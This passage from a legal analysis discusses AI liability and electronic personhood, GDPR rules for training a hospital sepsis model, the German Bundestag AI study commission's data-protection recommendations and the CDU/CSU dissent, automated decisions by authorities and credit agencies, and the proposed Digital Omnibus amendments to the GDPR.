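The status might still help in one accident case, where a company dissolves while its robots or software keep running, leaving no operator to sue. The victim could still sue an electronic person with its own assets. But nobody would be adding to its fund or paying its premiums, so the victim would again depend on money set aside earlier. A general compensation fund could provide the same protection.

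### After the 2017 resolution

In 2019 the Data Ethics Commission and the expert group advising the European Commission on liability either opposed legal personality for AI systems or saw no need for it. The European Parliament then stated in its resolution of 20 October 2020, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, that it was not necessary. This was less of a reversal than it appears, because the 2017 resolution had only asked for the idea to be examined.

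The reasoning appears in the draft reproduced in Parltrack's *81 Amendments of Javier NART related to 2020/2014(INL)*. According to the draft, AI systems may technically cause harm, but the harm is always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. That is a good reason to look for a human or a company to sue, but it does not by itself make any of them liable, since a robot can cause harm even when people build and deploy it with every care. Parliament needed its proposed rules for operators to cover such cases, but the EU never enacted them. The new product liability law does not cover such cases either, because it still requires a defect.

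According to the bookseller preigu's summary, Hawighorst's book, published in January 2026, concludes that legal personality for AI is theoretically feasible and could clarify some questions of contract and liability, but is not currently necessary. Introducing it would take considerable legislative work and is a political choice. She considers how the status might work in practice, including a human representative, a duty to register and assets to meet claims, and sees no need to add protective rights on moral grounds. Discussing these practical questions is more useful than asking whether machines are like people, although the example of the €50,000 robot suggests that most of the difficulty lies in the assets.

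Company law already offers much of what an electronic person would. An operator can place a robot in a GmbH, which needs €25,000 in share capital and a human managing director. The GmbH then operates the robot and owes any compensation, and its owner is normally not liable for its debts. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that some US company statutes go further and would allow software to control a company that has no human members. Using a company means parliament doesn't have to create a new legal status, and the producer remains liable for defects. But the pedestrian could still face a defendant with only €25,000 and a damaged robot. Because operators can already create that problem today, requiring insurance would protect her more than deciding whether robots can be persons.

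## Data protection and automated decisions

Data protection law applies as soon as a developer collects information about people to train an AI system, whereas liability law becomes relevant once a system has harmed someone. The GDPR does not mention AI, and its basic rules suit organisations that know in advance why they need each piece of data. But in machine learning, developers often gather a large data set first and find out during training which details are useful.

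### A model trained on patient records

Suppose a hospital wants to work with a software company to train a model on its records of 200,000 former patients. The model would warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection.

Under the principle of *purpose limitation*, the hospital must collect personal data for specific purposes and may not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. It collected these blood values to treat patients. The GDPR regards scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards, but it is debatable whether developing a commercial product counts as research.

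*Data minimisation* restricts the hospital to the data it needs for its purpose. The model does not need patients' names, but the developers may not know whether old prescriptions help to predict sepsis until they have tried them.

The hospital also needs a *legal basis*, one of the grounds on which the GDPR permits the use of personal data. According to Tsakiliotis, organisations that train AI most often rely on Article 6(1)(f), which lets them use data for a legitimate interest unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh it. For health data, Article 9 also requires a specific exception, such as explicit consent or a statute on research. Many former patients will never answer a letter asking for consent, and those who do may differ from the rest, which could make the model less accurate for everyone else.

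The hospital must inform the patients before it reuses their data. They can later ask what it does with the data and how. Linde's *KI und Recht* (2025), an Austrian legal handbook, describes such rights as particularly challenging for organisations whose AI systems make decisions in complex and opaque ways.

A patient who withdraws her consent can also demand erasure of her data. The hospital must keep her treatment file for ten years, but it can remove her data from the training set. The trained model is harder to correct, because training adjusted its internal numbers to her data along with everyone else's. Retraining without her record would solve the problem, but larger models are more expensive to retrain.

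Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply for contracts, statutes and explicit consent. The rule would probably cover a system that allocated intensive care beds by itself, but it does not cover an alarm that a doctor checks.

The hospital could avoid most of these duties by reliably anonymising the records. However, one opening thesis of the federal data protection commissioner's 2025 consultation on AI models was that complete anonymisation is usually not reliable, given the amount of data used in training. The response from the German digital policy association D64, *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), adds that strict anonymisation could deprive large language models of their central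 ability to represent and connect knowledge about the world. This is a serious objection for a chatbot, which should know who the chancellor is, but it matters much less for a sepsis model, which has no use for knowledge about named people.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle*, argue that trained models often consist of anonymous data, so the GDPR does not cover them. An insurer might then acquire the sepsis model and use it to estimate applicants' health risks. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose extending purpose limitation to models themselves. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's national data protection authorities cooperate, was more cautious about anonymity and said that authorities must check case by case whether someone could extract personal data from a model.

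### The recommendations of chapter 5.7

The study commission's recommendations on data protection are on pages 77 and 78 of its report. According to the Bundestag summary, it recommended that lawmakers and authorities:

- preserve the balance the GDPR has struck between data protection and innovation;
- clarify how its rules apply to AI systems where this is uncertain, in part through codes of conduct and certification;
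- evaluate these voluntary commitments after five years and, if need be, replace them with legal provisions;
- clarify the rules where the evaluation of the GDPR has revealed problems, without touching its fundamental principles;
- examine whether, and to what extent, it would make sense to criminalise intentional de-anonymisation.

The summary refers to "legal uncertainties" in general, without discussing purpose limitation, data minimisation, the legal basis or erasure individually. It addresses anonymisation more directly. Chapter 5.6 of the general report covers automated decisions by public authorities.

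idw's *Studie* reported that a later legal study by ATHENE, Germany's national research centre for applied cybersecurity, concluded that the existing framework was inadequate for big data and AI. The legal study's main example was anonymisation.

Under the GDPR, an industry association can draft a code of conduct, and a data protection authority can approve it. For the sepsis model, a code could specify which parts of a record developers may use, how to pseudonymise them, and when an erasure request requires retraining. But it could not supply a legal basis that the GDPR does not provide, so codes are useful for clarifying vague rules such as data minimisation but do little to ease the restrictions on health data.

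This approach seems to have produced little for AI. The codes with EU-wide reach that data protection authorities approved in 2021 concerned cloud services. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, falls under the AI Act and covers transparency, copyright and safety. On 12 December 2025, five years after the study commission's report, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities (Datenschutzkonferenz) called for legislation. Its *DSGVO-Reform* (2025) states that the development, training and operation of AI models and systems need rules in data protection law. This is close to the fallback the study commission had proposed, although the voluntary stage had barely taken place and there was hardly anything to evaluate.

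### The CDU/CSU dissent

Fourteen of the study commission's 38 members signed the CDU/CSU dissenting opinion on chapter 5.7 and on the summary's chapter about data. Eight were members of parliament and six were experts, including Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom and Sebastian Wieczorek.

The CDU/CSU parliamentary group had set out its general policy five months earlier in *Datenstrategie der Bundesregierung* (2020), a position paper of 26 May. The paper is separate from the dissent and is evidence of the group's aims, not of the dissent's wording. It called for a shift from data minimisation to *Datensorgfalt*, or care in handling data. Organisations would collect what was useful and handle it conscientiously, instead of collecting as little as possible.

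The group had several practical proposals:

- an explicit legal basis for anonymising data, since anonymisation is itself a use of personal data;
- more centralised supervision with more staff, and authorities that give more advice instead of only imposing penalties;
- binding advance rulings, like those a taxpayer can get from a tax office;
- audits by state-certified bodies for companies above a certain size, with results that data protection authorities would have to respect.

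Some of this is compatible with the majority's recommendations. The group also wanted industry to draft standards for authorities to recognise, which is similar to the idea of codes of conduct. The conflict is over data minimisation, one of the GDPR's fundamental principles, which the majority wanted to leave unchanged.

The group makes a strong argument that developers of learning systems who must justify every type of data in advance may exclude the one that would have revealed the pattern. Developers also need data on small groups of people to check whether a model works for those groups. A company that operates across Germany may deal with authorities that interpret the same rule differently, and large corporations can afford the necessary lawyers more easily than start-ups can. Under these conditions, a cautious hospital will not train a model to detect sepsis, and patients will be harmed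 when doctors notice the condition too late.

Defenders of minimisation can reply that it prohibits only unnecessary data, so a developer who needs 200,000 records can use them but must leave out the names. Careful handling is also hard to verify from outside, and it may end when a company changes owners or someone steals the data. Minimisation removes the risk of theft for data that an organisation does not collect. Ulrich Kelber, who headed the federal data protection authority from 2019 to 2024, said in a statement to the Bundestag that organisations could in many cases already use existing data lawfully if they employed techniques such as anonymisation and had modern, secure infrastructure.

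Much of the group's case concerns legal uncertainty, which its proposals for binding rulings and central supervision would reduce without weakening data minimisation. The position paper also recommends synthetic data, artificial records that reproduce the patterns of real ones, partly because they serve the goal of using less personal data. The case for abandoning data minimisation is strongest when nobody yet knows what the data will be used for, but this is also when patients have the most reason to object.

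### De-anonymisation and health data

The proposed criminal offence concerned deliberate attempts to identify individuals in anonymised data. For example, someone might search a hospital's anonymised data for a 43-year-old with a rare disease admitted on a certain date, and match the entry with a newspaper article. The study commission noted that such attempts were not a criminal offence. This was true in general, but the Federal Data Protection Act already punished some unauthorised uses of personal data for profit or to cause harm, which could cover what someone does after identifying a person.

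A penalty for de-anonymising data could make people more willing to share their data. It could also deter researchers who test whether anonymisation works, unless the law exempted them, and it would not stop culprits abroad.

A criminal ban on identifying people from anonymised data could reduce the protection it is meant to strengthen. Data count as anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the people in them. In the *Breyer* judgment of 2016, the EU Court of Justice said that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it. A ban could therefore help companies argue that weakly protected data are anonymous and outside the GDPR. To avoid this, it would have to come with technical standards for anonymisation.

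For health research, the study commission recommended that patients be able to release their data voluntarily and in stages, and to withdraw their permission. It called on lawmakers to quickly harmonise data protection law in the health sector on the basis of the GDPR. It also proposed a national register of medical care or a network of registers. *Enquete-Kommission KI veröffentlicht Ergebnisse*, an account of the findings by CDU member Andreas Steier, mentions decentralised trust centres as part of this system. Such centres typically keep the keys to pseudonyms away from the researchers who use the data.

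Germany's Health Data Use Act (*Gesundheitsdatennutzungsgesetz*) of March 2024 adopts part of this programme. One data protection authority can take the lead when a research project involves several federal states, which reduces conflicting interpretations. Hospitals may use their own treatment data for research and quality assurance without each patient's consent if they apply safeguards such as pseudonymisation. This would help the hospital develop its sepsis model, but would not allow it simply to hand the records to a company for the company's own purposes.

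The Act departs from the study commission's position on consent. Data from the electronic patient record are to go to a national research data centre unless the patient objects, so release remains voluntary in a sense, but silence now counts as agreement. This gives researchers a larger and more representative data set, but it will include data from people who never knew they had a choice.

The Act also sets criminal penalties for breaches of its confidentiality rules. These apply only to health data, so they are narrower than the offence the study commission wanted lawmakers to examine. They do not cover identifying people in anonymised location data or shopping records.

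### Decisions by public authorities

Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions that a statute authorises, if the statute protects the people affected. Chapter 5.6 of the general report identifies three German provisions on fully automated administrative acts, meaning binding decisions in individual cases that no official has examined. They are section 155 of the Fiscal Code for taxes, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code for social benefits, and section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act for general administration.

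The study commission concluded from these rules and the constitution that full automation is lawful only if a statute expressly provides for it and the decision is *bound*. The report describes a decision as bound when the law prescribes a fixed result once certain conditions are met (Schröder and Röspel). Words such as "must" in the law are typical signs. For example, once a tax office has accepted a taxpayer's figures, the law determines the amount of tax.

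Section 35a supports this reading most clearly, because it excludes decisions that involve discretion or a margin of assessment. Under the provisions on taxes and social benefits, the test is instead whether an official has reason to deal with the individual case. The study commission's stricter conclusion therefore depends partly on the constitutional right to judicial review.

For example, the law may allow, but not require, a building authority to order the demolition of an illegally built garage. If the owner sues, the court must check whether the authority considered the hardship for the owner and treated the neighbours' garages the same way. If a neural network trained on old cases had recommended the demolition, the court might not be able to tell whether either consideration played a part. The study commission therefore ruled out black-box systems in such cases, as mentioned earlier,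 and contrasted them with classical expert systems, whose fixed rules people can read. It applied the same reasoning to margins of assessment, such as an examiner's judgement of a thesis.

Nobody can look inside an official's head either. Courts review the written reasons, which officials sometimes invent after deciding. But an official has a legal duty to weigh the relevant considerations and can be questioned about them in court. A language model can write equally fluent reasons, but its text offers no comparable assurance that the considerations it lists influenced the result. Because a plausible explanation is easy to produce, the standard should be evidence of how the system decided.

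Authorities might try to avoid the issue by using AI only to advise officials. No statute regulated this use, and the study commission did not think it was always permissible without one. Under the German constitution, the state needs a statutory basis for measures that burden citizens. The advice itself could be such a measure if it restricts the official's freedom to decide. The more reliably research showed that officials typically follow a system's recommendations, the stronger the case for requiring a statute.

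This is a sensible test, but it needs careful measurement. If officials accept 98 percent of recommendations, they may be deferring to the machine, or the machine may be right 98 percent of the time. Researchers could tell which by inserting wrong recommendations into practice cases and counting how many the officials catch.

### Credit scores and explanations

The EU Court of Justice faced a similar problem in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency disclosed the score and a general outline of its method but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

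On 7 December 2023, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection. Only the agency knew how the score was calculated, but it would not have had to explain the score because the lender made the decision.

The judgment supports the study commission's reasoning about advice to officials. In both situations, the person who signs off at the end has not necessarily made the decision. The consequences differ, however, because the study commission inferred from German constitutional law that a statute might be needed, whereas a score that falls under Article 22 is prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies. The court also seriously doubted that Germany's existing rule on scoring satisfied the GDPR. The federal government proposed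 a new rule in 2024, but the Bundestag did not pass it before the 2025 election.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. On 27 February 2025, the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

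This is more specific than the study commission's general demand for clarity, and it helps a customer who wants to find an error. It still leaves operators of neural networks with a technical problem. They can accurately tell a customer that a higher income would have changed the result, but that may reveal little about how the network combined hundreds of other details.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

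On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Germany had already sent the Commission suggestions for simplifying the regulation, according to Frankfurt School (2026). The proposed amendments are separate from the changes to the AI Act that entered into force in July 2026. The GDPR's current text continues to apply unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt the amendments.

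A new Article 88c would confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. Developers would still have to weigh that interest against those of the people concerned, who could object to the use of their data. This would settle an argument about the legal basis that many companies already use. The article also singles out AI in a regulation that otherwise applies to all technologies, so a company might get clearer permission for a neural network than for ordinary statistics.

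A new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive data that end up in AI training sets. Developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and to remove any they find. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the system's output. The German Bar Association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) welcomed in principle the attempt to deal with AI training through these two articles.

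The proposal would also narrow the definition of personal data by stating that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the people concerned. The Court of Justice had moved in this direction in September 2025, holding that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal for every recipient. If the software company received the hospital's records without the key and had no realistic way to identify anyone, it could argue that the GDPR did not apply to it. The hospital, which holds the key, would still have to comply.

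The study commission said that reform should leave the GDPR's principles intact, and these changes differ in how far they do so. Confirming legitimate interests as a basis for AI training is mostly a clarification. A narrower definition of personal data affects every principle, because none of them applies to data outside the definition. The exception for sensitive data is designed for developers who come across health data incidentally, so it would do little for the sepsis model. A hospital that deliberately trains a model on patient records would still need consent or a research statute.
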